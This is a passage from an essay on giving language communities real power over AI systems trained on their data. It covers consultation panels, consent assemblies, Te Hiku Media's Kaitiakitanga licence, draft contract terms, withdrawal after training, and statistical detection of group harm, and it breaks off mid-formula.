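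A 30-person panel that matches the population gives a 10 per cent minority only three seats. If a small group faces a harm that others don't, the developer should give it extra seats or a separate meeting. The developer should then say publicly that the panel is not a representative sample of the community, so that nobody reads its votes as an opinion poll.

CHIRON's scholars selected communities themselves rather than by lottery. They brainstormed a list of those most at risk and narrowed it by considering factors such as how diverse and how organised each community was and whether the scholars shared its identity. Shared identity probably made the conversations easier, but using it as a criterion also made a community with no scholar on the team less likely to be chosen.

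The scholars recruited panel members through their own networks and advertisements on Twitter. Most members were young adults, most seemed to have had some college education, and all spoke English. Such a panel can produce good ideas, but its views are weak evidence of what Black or LGBTQ+ people in general want.

The advertisements also attracted fake applicants, some of whom posed as several people. A scholar screened the candidates with five-minute interviews, which worked but took a lot of time. The language developer could instead hold a short chat in the language, as long as it did not turn away people like the emigrant's daughter who understands every word but answers in another language.

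### Pay and preparation

CHIRON paid members by the hour, for preparation as well as meetings. Members reported their own preparation time, and the project rounded meeting times up to the nearest half hour. Payments sometimes arrived late because the host organisation's systems were not set up to pay community members as professionals. Kalweit and colleagues think the delays may have lost them some trust.

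Most developers can afford proper pay. If thirty speakers attend six three-hour meetings and prepare for three hours before each one, they will work 1,080 hours in total, which costs €27,000 at €25 an hour. Kyi and colleagues suggest that organisers also consider paying for travel, childcare and time off work. Without such help, the panel will over-represent people who are retired, well off or employed by an organisation that wants them there.

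Members need to understand the subject well enough to argue with the people who built the product. CHIRON sent out animated videos, two and a half to seven minutes long, about a fictional case, and designed its activities to work on a phone. Members received a guidebook and did a practice exercise before they analysed any interviews. Even so, they often confused research on stored samples with research that collects new ones. The professionals who tried the toolkit had the same trouble, so the confusion was probably due more to the subject than to the members.

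The language developer could play its panel a synthetic voice with the shortened vowel, show the model's predictions and explain how often such predictions are wrong. Members should also hear from someone who opposes the feature, and they should choose some of the experts themselves.

Who runs the discussion also matters, because an employee who has spent two years on a feature will find it hard to moderate a debate about scrapping it. In CHIRON, facilitators from the communities led the discussion, and the host organisation's scholar attended the first-phase meetings only to handle administrative tasks.

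### Dissent and the duty to reply

Meeting notes tend to record what people agreed on. CHIRON sent its notes to members for correction and also recorded the meetings, and some members used the recordings to address absent scholars, starting with "I want the project team to know". People in the same group sometimes had such different experiences that they wanted different things. Objectors should write their own statements for the published record, because the developer may understate their objections.

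The developer should then answer every recommendation in writing, by a date it fixed before the first meeting. CHIRON's "Trustworthiness Calculator" shows why the answer needs detail. The LGBTQ+ group wanted something like a consumer review site for reviewing researchers, so that those who mishandled data would face consequences. The scholars feared that reviews would reproduce the reviewers' biases and dropped the idea. Members kept pressing for it, and the scholars eventually built a questionnaire that scores researchers on their own practices and points them to parts of the toolkit.

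Kalweit and colleagues say that members responded well to the calculator, and it would not exist without their persistence. But members had asked for a way for others to judge researchers, and with the finished calculator researchers judge themselves. Marking the request "adopted" in a list of recommendations would hide that difference. A useful reply lists what members asked for next to what they got, and lets them say whether the calculator still serves their purpose.

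### Attendance and trust

In May 2024 the project invited all 29 members to review the trial version, and 14 (48 per cent) came to a meeting. In July, 11 (38 per cent) took part in the second round, including one who sent comments by email. Eleven also took part in the final phase. By then the project had merged the four groups, and Kalweit and colleagues accept that some communities may have had less of a voice than others.

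They report that the long engagement built trust. As an example, they cite the last meeting of the first phase, where members of the Black group suggested that hospitals test clinical algorithms on White patients first, to make sure the tools were harmless before using them on Black patients. People might not say that to strangers. The organisers also acted in ways that tend to earn trust. When the 2023 wildfires on Maui affected members of the Indigenous group, they dropped the next meeting's agenda and opened the call to anyone who wanted to talk.

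However, nobody measured trust before and after the project, or compared it with trust in a project that met people only once. Kalweit and colleagues describe the algorithm conversation as a sign of trust within the group, which is different from trust in the institution that convened it. The dropouts make the question harder to settle. Suppose the 11 people who stayed would rate their trust at 4 out of 5 and the 18 who left would rate it at 2. Asking only those who stayed would give an average of 4, but the average for all 29 would be about 2.8.

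The project also did not measure whether the toolkit made any study less harmful. Members who read interviews with people trying it out disagreed about its effect. One thought it reminded researchers that there were people behind the data. Another thought the researchers wanted the members to act as an authority for them, and were mainly interested in "feeling better about what one is doing". Before members saw the interviews, a scholar cut batches of up to 167 pages to 40 or fewer, choosing the passages most relevant to the toolkit's impact. This saved the members time, but it also let the scholar decide which evidence they would judge.

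### A company panel, a public vote and an assembly

A company can keep a panel going for years without tying it to a single project. Google researchers have run the Equitable AI Research Roundtable since 2019, with paid outside experts in law, education, economic development and other fields. *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)* (Smith-Loud, Smart et al., 2023) describes how a product team shows the experts what a tool does and where it has already failed, and the experts point out other harms and possible remedies.

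In one case, teams wanted the roundtable to validate methods of estimating users' demographic traits so they could compare a product's performance across groups. The experts said the deeper issue was whether people could trust a big technology company to hold such data. More accurate estimates would not have addressed that concern. A team that consulted only statisticians might never have heard it.

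The roundtable has no veto and is not a formal part of Google's AI governance. Google's researchers selected its first members, who were mostly professors and research directors at non-profits. These members know a great deal about disadvantaged groups, but those groups did not choose them and cannot remove them. The evidence that the roundtable works comes from its organisers and members, reviewing their own sessions. They list changes a team may make afterwards, such as diversifying a dataset or abandoning a use, but do not count how many teams made them.

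Collective Constitutional AI consulted far more people, but much more briefly. In constitutional AI, a model learns to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 US adults to help write one. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the request as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used an online platform called Polis to vote on rules or add their own.

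*C3AI* (2025) explains that the organisers used the votes to select rules, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that four of the project's leaders turned the public's input into the constitution. It also reports that the resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well at other tasks. These findings are stronger evidence than CHIRON or the roundtable provides, because they come from tests of the product. They also show that public input need not make a model worse.

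A small community would get little from such a process. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) sees the result as a step towards more democratic AI, but notes that the process involves a kind of majority rule. If the 10,000 speakers lived in a country of 340 million, a random sample of 1,000 people would have about a 3 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Participants also could not easily check how their rules affected the model. When *C3AI* appeared, nobody had investigated how closely a model follows any specific principle in its constitution.

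Kyi and colleagues would give a panel more power than either of these schemes does. In their proposal, a regulator or company that wants to use people's data requests a "consent assembly" of randomly selected people, run by a neutral body such as a data protection authority. The company can present its case, but members also hear from independent experts. The assembly can accept the use, accept it on conditions or reject it. A regulator or company that departs from the recommendation has to explain why and consider convening another assembly. Individuals could still opt out, and a change in technology would require a new assembly with new members.

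One of their two invented examples concerns a start-up that wants to train an image generator on photographs from several online platforms. The platforms cannot trace everyone who appears in the pictures, so the assembly includes people who never had an account. The assembly refuses consent to the training. In the language case, an assembly could include some of the 9,700 speakers who gave no data. An expert on citizens' assemblies reviewed the examples for realism, but nobody has yet tested a consent assembly.

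The proposal would pass on only recommendations that at least 75 per cent of members support. Kyi and colleagues cite a study of similar panels in which three-quarters of proposals had more than 90 per cent agreement, so the threshold may be easier to reach than it sounds. But it does little to protect a small minority. If four of 40 members are from the hills, a recommendation that all four oppose can still pass with 90 per cent support. Kyi and colleagues suggest separate assemblies for groups with particular concerns, which would help but take more time and money.

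The group could also deadlock. If 24 of the 40 want to refuse and 16 want to accept, neither side has the 30 votes it needs. The rules should set a default for this case in advance. For health data, the sensible default is that the developer may not use it.

| | CHIRON | Equitable AI Research Roundtable | Collective Constitutional AI | Consent assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who takes part** | 29 members of four communities | Outside experts | About 1,000 US adults | A random panel of people affected |
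| **Who selects them** | The project's scholars | Google's researchers | The two organisers, who sought a roughly representative sample | A neutral body, by lottery |
| **What power they have** | Advice, and a share in the analysis | Advice | Votes on rules that the organisers then rewrite | To accept, set conditions or refuse |
| **Evidence so far** | An account by scholars and facilitators | An account by organisers and members | Tests of the trained model | None, only invented examples |

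A small standing panel would suit the language developer's ongoing decisions about the keyboard, because its members would get to know the product. The health feature needs something closer to an assembly, with seats for the 500 neighbours in the next valley and a promise to respect a refusal.

### Meetings about Indigenous languages

Companies and international bodies have begun to hold meetings about the kind of language data in this case. On 22 September 2026 UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre that works on data governance, held a meeting in New York that included Indigenous leaders, technologists, foundations and companies. UNESCO published the conclusions a month later. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) summarises them as a call to go beyond including Indigenous peoples and give them real decision-making power from the earliest stages of system design. The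 main proposal was "data commons", shared arrangements through which communities set the conditions for using their linguistic and cultural data.

The meeting transferred no such power. AIthropology Lab stresses that it was a non-binding dialogue, and that a technology company took part alongside the communities that should be setting the terms. The practical follow-up is a six-month programme of training and mentoring for five or six Indigenous-led projects. The GovLab's announcement, *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons*, concedes that communities too often have limited influence over how others collect and use their data.

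The Open Data Policy Lab's application form, *New Commons Incubator for Indigenous Languages and Cultures*, gives Indigenous data experts and representatives a real say by having them judge the proposals, but the organisers' steering committee selects the judges. A letter explaining the applicant's relationship with an Indigenous community was optional. Without one, the judges may find it harder to tell whether the community backs the project. Applications closed on 14 August, more than five weeks before the New York meeting, so the discussion there came too late to change the rules for this round.

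The day before that meeting, the Gates Foundation announced a much larger effort, a coalition of 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, to make AI work better in underrepresented languages. It aims to reach more than 3 billion people in five years. Pollard (2026) reported in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* that the partners were still working out its governance. Language communities could therefore still gain a share in the decisions, although the partners had already set the target.

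### What companies usually do

Most companies seem to do much less to involve people than official guidance recommends. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reviewed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector. Twenty-six of those organisations recommended involving people to rebalance decision-making power, and 26 recommended it to understand the setting in which a system would be used. Twenty-two thought it would help developers anticipate risks.

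The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. The most common reason for involving outsiders was to understand their needs, which 58 per cent chose. Only 11 per cent wanted to give agency to the people a system affects. Typical users took part in 58 per cent of cases. Affected people who do not use the system, such as callers whose voices an insurer might analyse, took part in 11 per cent, although 32 per cent of respondents said their system affected such people. So at least about two-thirds of the respondents whose systems affected non-users involved none of them. The researchers found no statistical evidence that companies were more likely to involve a group if they expected to affect it.

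Outsiders mostly tested prototypes (42 per cent) or usability (41 per cent), after the company had decided what the system was for. None of the ten interviewees had decided a system's purpose together with its users or others it would affect. Eight said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with their company's commercial interests. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

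The sample was mostly male and based in the UK, and ten interviews are too few to show how common such pressure is. Kallina and colleagues mentioned stakeholder involvement when recruiting, which probably attracted people who care about it, so practice elsewhere may be worse than these figures suggest.

They conclude that companies are unlikely to change without outside pressure, and propose that the law require an impact assessment at the start of a project. The company would have to report how it had agreed the system's purpose with the people affected. This would address the timing problem, which good facilitation cannot fix. But the assessment could become another form to fill in, so a regulator would need to hear from the people whose agreement the company reports.

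### Signs that a convening was only for show

A speaker who receives an invitation, or an official who reads about a meeting afterwards, can look for these signs:

- The developer had announced a launch date or signed a sales contract before it asked whether to build the feature.
- The invitation did not say whether members would advise, share the decision or hold a veto.
- Known critics received no invitation, or the developer counted the people who came and left out those who refused.
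- Members were unpaid, or saw the material for the first time at the meeting, while everyone on the other side of the table was on a salary and had prepared for weeks.
- The published summary contains no disagreement, and the members never had a chance to correct it.
- The developer uses members' names or photographs to suggest that the community approves.
- Nobody can name anything that changed. Kalweit and colleagues cite a review of community engagement in medical research in which researchers often struggled to recall how their studies had used what people told them.

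None of these signs is conclusive. A plan may stay the same because the panel liked it, and a small charity may be unable to pay anyone. A more revealing test is to ask the developer, before the first meeting, which answers from the panel would make it change or abandon the feature. If it cannot name any, it should call the event a briefing, so that invited speakers can decide whether to attend.

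## Agreeing terms that benefit both sides

Suppose an assembly of speakers refuses the health feature but approves the keyboard. The developer now needs more recordings, especially of children and hill speakers, and the speakers want to know what they will get in return. Their approval doesn't settle who may use the finished model, who earns money from it or what happens if the speakers change their minds, so the two sides need written terms.

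### What makes terms mutual

Mutuality is an arrangement in which both sides depend on each other, share decisions and benefits, and owe each other duties. Yeoman (2013), in *Making It Mutual*, associates it with organisations whose ownership and governance express equality, fairness and respect through democratic decisions. One example is a building society owned by its savers. In later work, including *Meaningfulness and organising for sustainable futures*, Yeoman treats mutuality as an "organising principle" for joint undertakings in general. Participants work out together what they ought to do, so each needs an effective way to be heard. Yeoman pairs this principle with the value of meaningfulness, because working together should let people discover and protect what matters to them.

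People also use "mutual" loosely, so a developer could apply it to almost any deal. Khattak (2024), in *The Meaning and Value of Mutuality*, interviewed 36 senior managers and executives in UK financial services and describes "mutuality" as poorly defined and inconsistently used.

Koskimies and Kinder, in *Mutuality in AI-enabled new public service solutions*, make mutual benefit easier to check by asking who holds power and control. In what they call market mutuality, a provider consults its customers and adjusts the product to their preferences but keeps control. In social mutuality, users help to define the problem and shape the solution, and both sides learn from each other. A proposed service must solve the citizens' problem, build in learning on both sides, and divide power in a way the citizens accept. The participants keep revising the proposal until they agree, perhaps on a compromise.

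Koskimies and Kinder also think mutuality can include giving without expecting anything back. That suits one of their examples, volunteers who write free software together. It would be poor advice for speakers dealing with a company that plans to sell access to its model, because the company would earn money from what they gave for free.

An agreement can include consultation, payment and charity, and so look mutual, but still give speakers no say over the model. A developer that consults speakers can still ignore them. If it pays each contributor €100 for recordings, it owes them nothing more, however much it later makes from the model. If it donates tablets to village schools, the pupils benefit, but the developer chose the gift and can stop giving.

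### Ethics at the end of the project

Koskimies and Kinder looked for mutuality in Finland, whose government wants the country to become a European centre for ethical AI. In spring 2020 they interviewed ten people for an hour each: five senior policymakers, two private-sector developers, two funders of innovation and a university AI expert. They avoided the words "trust" and "mutuality" so that interviewees would describe their work in their own terms.

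Most interviewees thought their projects were at too early a stage to need an ethical evaluation. One, from the prime minister's office, warned that if officials wait until a system is nearly ready, the discussion comes too late to change it. Users had little part in defining the problems the projects were meant to solve. An official at the Ministry of Finance described the citizen in these projects as fictive, a filler term. Another interviewee admitted that officials had not determined what "human-centric" meant, although European guidelines stress it. Koskimies and Kinder conclude that developers were taking only a few actions to achieve mutuality.

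The researchers were studying policy, so they interviewed no service users, and the study can't show what users wanted or whether they felt excluded. It is also small, old and specific to Finland. But the interviewees had no obvious reason to exaggerate their own failings, and Kallina and colleagues later found the same timing problem in companies.

Some of the Finnish interviewees doubted that citizens could contribute much, since people struggle to say what they need from a service they have never seen. Yet interviewees reported more user involvement in projects led by non-profits, especially those for marginal groups. That suggests the problem is partly how officials and companies run projects. A villager can easily say that she wants a keyboard that accepts her grandmother's spelling, even if she has no opinion about model architecture.

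### When a better portrayal brings no benefit

A developer may reply that speakers already benefit because the model will portray them more accurately. Dalal, Hall and Johnson, in *Who benefits from “inclusion” in Generative AI?*, test this reasoning with an invented case. A technology company invites Thuy, a cultural preservation activist in Vietnam, to label photographs of Vietnamese artefacts. Both want the company's image generator to depict the country better. The company pays her once and keeps the data and the model.

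Thuy's neighbours might benefit from using the generator themselves. But the company can put the improved version behind a paywall and charge the community for something its members' work made possible. Some neighbours also lack a reliable internet connection or cannot use the interface.

Vietnamese people might also benefit when others use the image generator. An advertising agency, for example, could show millions of viewers accurate pictures of Vietnamese life. But Dalal and colleagues cite media scholars who argue that such visibility does not by itself improve anyone's material circumstances. It can even make them worse. A textbook publisher that can generate convincing pictures may stop consulting and paying Vietnamese people. An accurate generator is also more useful to someone who wants to impersonate or degrade them.

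Dalal and colleagues map who depends on whom:

- The company depends on community members for data.
- Publishers, advertisers and artists depend on the company for an accurate model.
- Community members depend on those publishers, advertisers and artists to portray them well in public.
- Community members also depend on the company to make the model accurate and respectful, to offer a version they can afford and use, and to protect them from misuse.

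The company has what it needs as soon as Thuy finishes labelling, but her benefit depends on what many other people do afterwards. Suppose she benefits only if the model is accurate, publishers use it well, and readers then treat Vietnamese people better. If each has an independent 60 per cent chance, the chance of all three is *0.6³*, or about 22 per cent.

The scenario draws on its authors' experience of research with communities, but they have not measured how often participants end up like Thuy. They support community participation and want developers to be honest about what participants can expect. An accurate portrayal also has some value even without payment. A speaker is better off if her prospective landlord reads a fair description of her community instead of an insult.

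How far the argument applies to the language case depends on the product. Speakers use the keyboard themselves, so a free version that works offline would benefit them directly. The chat model's answers reach them mostly through officials and journalists, so a more accurate answer about the clinic would not help them if the health office ignored it.

### Why the terms must cover the trained model

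Thuy's company could promise to delete her labels and still keep everything its model had learned from them. In *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in the arts by separating three layers of control. *Storage* covers where files are kept and who can access them. *Circulation* covers the terms on which work is shared, such as credit, payment and withdrawal. *Learning* covers who may train a model, and who may then use, adapt, share or retire it.

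Artists have established control over the first two layers. The TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative, formed in 2023 when a gallery dissolved and returned its assets to its artists. Each studio keeps its own archive, members vote every quarter on who looks after the shared system, and the trust redistributes a commission on sales each year. A member can withdraw a work from the archive but has no equivalent way to withdraw it from a model trained on it.

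At the learning layer, artists' agreements so far mostly cover only consent to training. Fifteen British choirs agreed to record a dataset for an exhibition by Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, but they do not decide who may adapt the resulting model or what happens to it after the exhibition closes.

Keeping data on people's devices doesn't solve this. In federated learning, each device calculates an update to the model from its owner's data and sends only that update to a central server, which combines it with updates from other devices. Google's Gboard keyboard works this way, and Google keeps the resulting model. The language developer could copy this design and truthfully promise never to collect anyone's messages, but its model could still erase regional spelling.

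Perry and colleagues propose four principles:

1. Let people set terms for the trained model as well as the data.
2. Explain those terms at the moment of contribution, in the contributor's own vocabulary.
3. Design the system to record and respect refusal.
4. Decide openly who maintains the shared resource and how to pay for that work.

These principles are based on a survey of existing projects, and nobody has yet tested them as a complete system. Perry and colleagues list withdrawal after training as an open problem.

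### Te Hiku Media and its licence

Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, had already written terms for its models. It began in 1990 as a radio station in New Zealand's Far North and belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes. Its own account, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), explains that staff had thousands of hours of archived recordings and found it laborious to transcribe native speakers by hand. In 2018 they won funding to teach computers te reo Māori, the Māori language.

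Te Hiku recorded elders first, but needed far more speech. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of recordings. NVIDIA supplies software that Te Hiku uses, so its blog is also promotional. Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that Te Hiku's speech recognition is 92 per cent accurate for Māori and 82 per cent accurate for bilingual speech.

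Te Hiku attributes its success in gathering data partly to the trust it built as a tribal broadcaster. It also made a promise about the data, which it calls a Kaitiakitanga License. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, and Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Any benefit from the data must go back to its source. Te Hiku does not release Māori data openly, and handles requests for it under *tikanga*, or Māori customs.

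Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* extends this guardianship to models derived from the data and to tools built with those models, a step that Perry and colleagues find missing in the arts. Te Hiku objects to open access, arguing that outsiders would gain more from it because most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from it.

*How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) describes the main terms for outside users of Te Hiku's language tools. Users may not use the tools for surveillance or tracking, to build collections of Māori language, or to mine Māori data, and they must sign a legally binding agreement to this effect before getting access. Te Hiku Media states that the licence for Kaituhi, a transcription tool, also prohibits using it to build Māori language models.

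People who supply data get different rights depending on the tool. Anyone who uploads recordings to Kaituhi remains their guardian. Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of recordings shared through Rongo, a pronunciation app, and may use them to improve its models, within the purposes of the licence. Te Hiku calls the licence "living" and reserves the right to change it. A company that set these terms for speakers would be keeping control for itself. The terms are easier to defend here because the tribes own Te Hiku, but a contributor from another tribe has less influence over it.

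Te Hiku can enforce its licence terms against people who sign them, and it decides who gets access. It has much less power over everyone else. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy, so the best defence may be Māori communities themselves. The licence does not bind a company that trains on Māori speech from other sources. Te Hiku's page *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* describes OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper as another case study in colonisation.

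Māori also disagree about licences. Taiuru, a Māori writer on data sovereignty, argues that people discussing the subject have typically ignored traditional Māori models of property and adopted licences that conflict with Māori sovereignty. Taiuru proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku's original.

Te Hiku's language platform, Papa Reo, has seven years of government funding that began in 2020, according to a release published by RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, so that funding is close to its end. Work on other layers continues. In June, Mathieson (2026) reported in *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* on a new storage network for Māori organisations that runs independently of government sites. In November, the technologist Amber Craig told Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, that people at Papawai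 Marae, a Māori community centre, were considering how to recover data about their land and water and host it there. Craig fears that companies will otherwise sell Māori knowledge back to Māori, much as Thuy's company does with its pictures.

Te Hiku shows that a community organisation can build a useful model and set terms for it. It is weaker evidence that a community can get such terms from a company, because the tribes own the developer. Google did work with the Māori Language Commission on the pronunciation of place names (Tukaki, 2026, *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy*), but that is a much narrower task than building a general language model.

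### Draft terms for the language model

The speakers first need someone who can sign, because neither the language council nor the contributors have the authority to do so for everyone. One solution is a trust whose board all adult speakers elect, including emigrants. The trust could also hold the recordings, as a version of the "data commons" that participants at UNESCO's New York meeting proposed. It and the developer might then sign something like this:

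| Clause | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| **Scope** | These terms cover the recordings, every model trained or adapted with them, and every model trained on those models' outputs. |
| **Permitted uses** | The developer may offer transcription, typing suggestions and answers that name their sources. Any other use needs a vote of speakers. |
| **Banned uses** | Nobody may use the model to infer anyone's health from their voice, to identify or imitate a person without permission, or to speak as "the community". |
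| **Access** | Speakers get the keyboard free, with a version that works offline. Other users sign these terms and reach the model through the developer's servers. The developer releases no downloadable copy of the full model without a separate vote. |
| **Income and services** | The trust receives 5 per cent of revenue from outside customers, and at least €8,000 a year. Twice a year, the developer and teachers check how well the model handles regional forms, and the developer corrects the faults they find. |
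| **Refusal and withdrawal** | Anyone may refuse to contribute, or withdraw recordings later, and keep the keyboard. Speakers may end the agreement by a vote. |
| **Criticism** | Nobody loses money or access for criticising the developer, the trust or the model. |
| **Changes** | Both sides must agree to any change. The terms expire after three years unless both renew them, and they bind anyone who buys the company or the model. |

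The ban on health inferences covers "anyone", so it also protects the 500 neighbours in the next valley, who need not sign or even know about it. It also follows a principle of Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network. Wintec's *data sovereignty* guide records that the network wants people to avoid analysis that stigmatises or blames Māori, because it can harm them collectively as well as individually. The developer should also discard the questionnaires, since a promise not to use health data is safer if the developer no longer has any.

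The scope clause includes outputs because otherwise a rival could ask the model a million questions and train its own model on the answers. The check on regional forms is adapted from conditions in the RNZ release, which include a review of how well the tools handle dialect and names no longer in use.

A share of revenue is safer for the trust than a share of profit. Suppose outside customers pay €200,000 a year and the model costs €150,000 to run. Five per cent of the revenue and 20 per cent of the profit both come to €10,000. But if the company charges another €50,000 of head-office expenses to the project, there is no profit left to share, while a share of revenue would still give the trust €10,000.

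Each speaker would get €1 if the €10,000 were divided among all of them, or each contributor would get about €33 and the rest of the community nothing. The trust could do more with the whole sum, for example by paying someone to record elderly hill speakers. The developer should pay contributors separately for their time, so that they don't have to wait for the model to make money.

### What withdrawal can mean after training

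Withdrawing a recording before training is simple, because the developer only has to delete it. After training, as Perry and colleagues write, "a model does not forget on request". The developer can then offer four things, and the terms should state which of them a contributor will get.

- **Deletion from the files.** The developer erases her recordings and leaves them out of future training. This is cheap, but the current model keeps what it learned from them.
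- **Retraining.** The developer trains a new model from scratch without her recordings. This removes their influence, provided that the starting model and the other training data contain no trace of them.
- **Unlearning.** The developer adjusts the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from her. This costs less than retraining, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains.
- **Retirement.** The developer switches the model off on its own servers, though any downloaded copies remain.

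Suppose one contributor withdraws each month and a training run costs €5,000. Retraining after every withdrawal would cost €60,000 a year. Retraining once a year would cost €5,000 but could leave a withdrawn voice in use for almost twelve months. Retraining every quarter would cost €20,000 a year and limit the wait to about three months, which seems a reasonable compromise for the keyboard. A contributor whose abusive former husband could recognise her voice needs a faster remedy, so the developer should switch off any feature that could reproduce her voice until the model is retrained.

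The developer should explain all this before anyone makes a recording, in words such as "You can delete your recording at any time. Once we have trained the model on it, removing its effect will take up to three months."

One person's withdrawal, like one person's refusal to consent, barely changes how the model affects the group, even if the developer perfectly retrains the model without that person's data. Changing that effect substantially takes a collective decision. If speakers vote to end the agreement, the developer could have 90 days to switch off its servers and delete its copies. Keyboards already on people's phones could keep working without updates, so that a pupil doesn't lose her spelling checker the week before an exam.

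### Can terms be mutual when power is unequal?

A company with lawyers and investors can write terms that sound fair but favour itself. Koskimies and Kinder mention an older theory of interdependence, which concerns whether partners depend equally on each other. In the language case they may not, because the developer can turn to another language, while the speakers may have no other company willing to build them a keyboard.

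Partnerships with better intentions have run into the same problem. In *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people from non-profits, international organisations and government services that had worked with technical teams on "AI for social good". Funders and technical teams often pushed the community organisations' goals aside. Only two of the 14 projects had been deployed, though some were still under way. The participants wanted to co-lead projects from the start.

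The speakers still have some power, because they can refuse to supply data. Dalal and colleagues call this "data leverage" and think researchers should explain it to contributors before discussing pay. This leverage is greatest before training, because once the developer has 300 hours of speech, a refusal can only hold back the next improvement. The speakers should therefore sign an agreement before they record, then hand over recordings in batches, each after the developer has kept its promises on the last. An independent lawyer, chosen by the trust and paid by the developer, would also help.

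This reply works less well for speakers whose voices are already online, because a company can train on those recordings without asking. Te Hiku was also in an unusually strong position, with its own archive and public funding. Māori make up about 17 per cent of New Zealand's population and have a founding treaty that upholds their authority over treasured things. A community of 10,000 with none of these advantages may get only a short contract with a few firm bans. It should still prefer that to a long contract full of promises to "work together", which commit the developer to very little.

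### Can a benefit buy silence?

If the trust receives €10,000 a year from the developer and €2,000 from everyone else, a quarrel with the developer puts five-sixths of its budget at risk. Even if the developer makes no threats, the trust's board may decide that the teachers' complaint about spelling can wait.

The criticism clause covers only open retaliation. The developer could reduce the trust's dependence on its money by paying each year's minimum in advance and continuing to pay it for a year after either side ends the agreement. A separate body, funded by a school authority or a foundation, should receive complaints, so that the people who spend the income do not decide which complaints to pursue. The trust should also publish the payments it receives.

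Some pressure will remain, because people who like the keyboard may resent a neighbour who puts it at risk. Loyalty can have a similar effect without money. Lin and colleagues found that people in community organisations kept believing in their projects' potential when the results fell short, and still valued the reduced goals. They may have been right to, since a small gain can be worth having, but a partner's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the original promises were kept. A yearly list comparing promises with results would be a better check.

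### When a group wants no model

Agreeing mutual terms depends on both sides wanting what they are bargaining over. Dalal and colleagues describe queer scholars who noticed that AI voice cloning worked less well for gay speakers. The scholars decided against building a better version because people could use it to monitor, appropriate or mock gay voices. By the usual measures, the poorer performance was a fairness gap to close, but the scholars thought closing it could do more harm than good.

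A refusal like this is compatible with mutuality, because mutuality requires that either side can walk away. The developer should offer "no model" as an option, and accept that choice without asking again every few months. The two sides can also choose something between building everything and building nothing. Telkom University's article describes a Māori voice model that a researcher named Keegan has held back from public release. Keegan is talking to three tribes about becoming its guardians, because he thinks that role belongs to them and not to his university. Catalyst IT, a company in Wellington, has donated a year of hosting and computing power. The tribes will need another source of support if they want to keep the model running after that.

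Refusal can also hurt members who want the technology. Suppose 60 per cent of speakers vote against any model and 40 per cent want the keyboard. If the majority objects to the chatbot that answers as "we", the developer can build only the keyboard, using volunteers' recordings. If the majority objects because any keyboard will standardise the language's spelling, the volunteers' consent is not enough, since the change will affect everyone's children. In that case, the developer should wait and return only if the speakers ask it to.

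The speakers' refusal binds only the developer that agreed to respect it, so another company may still build the model from whatever recordings it can find. The speakers should publish their refusal, with their reasons and the vote count, so that the next company cannot claim that nobody objected.

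## Detecting harm after release and letting groups contest it

Terms that ban using the model to guess people's health help only if someone notices violations. Suppose a regional insurer signs the terms but runs its recorded calls through the model anyway. It wrongly surcharges 20 per cent of customers who speak the minority language and 10 per cent of everyone else. A minority-language speaker who is surcharged sees a higher premium on her bill, with no explanation.

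She can't infer much from the bill. An insurer that treated speakers like everyone else would still surcharge one in ten of them, and the unfair insurer surcharges only twice that share. If she asks five other speakers, the chance that at least one has also had a surcharge is 67 per cent with the unfair insurer and 41 per cent with a fair one. To learn more, she would need to know how often the insurer surcharges people who don't speak the language, and only the insurer has those figures.

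### A database of complaints

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to supply the missing comparison. People who think a system has harmed them send reports to a public database. Each report concerns one named system and records features of the person, such as age, sex or language. The database's administrator also needs to know the make-up of the system's users. Existing catalogues of AI accidents, by contrast, mostly list large one-off events.

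For each group, the administrator compares two shares. Call the group's share of all users *μ₀* and its share of reports *μ*. The test looks for evidence that

*μ > β × μ₀*,

where the administrator chooses *β* (beta). At *β* = 1, any over-representation counts. At *β* = 2, the group must file more than twice its share.

Suppose speakers are 10 per cent of the insurer's customers and file 22 of the first 100 complaints. If they filed only their share, the expected number would be 10, with a standard deviation of

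*√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3*.

The excess of 12 complaints is therefore 4 standard deviations. A count of 22 or more would occur by chance alone about 3 times in 10,000.

That figure assumes that someone picked the group in advance and looked once. An administrator who checks many groups after every new complaint has many more chances of a false alarm. One of the tests that Dai and colleagues adapt allows for this by raising the bar. After *t* complaints, with *k* groups under test, a group's count must exceed

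*tβμ₀ + C × √(2.07t × ln(k(2 + log₂t)² / α))*.

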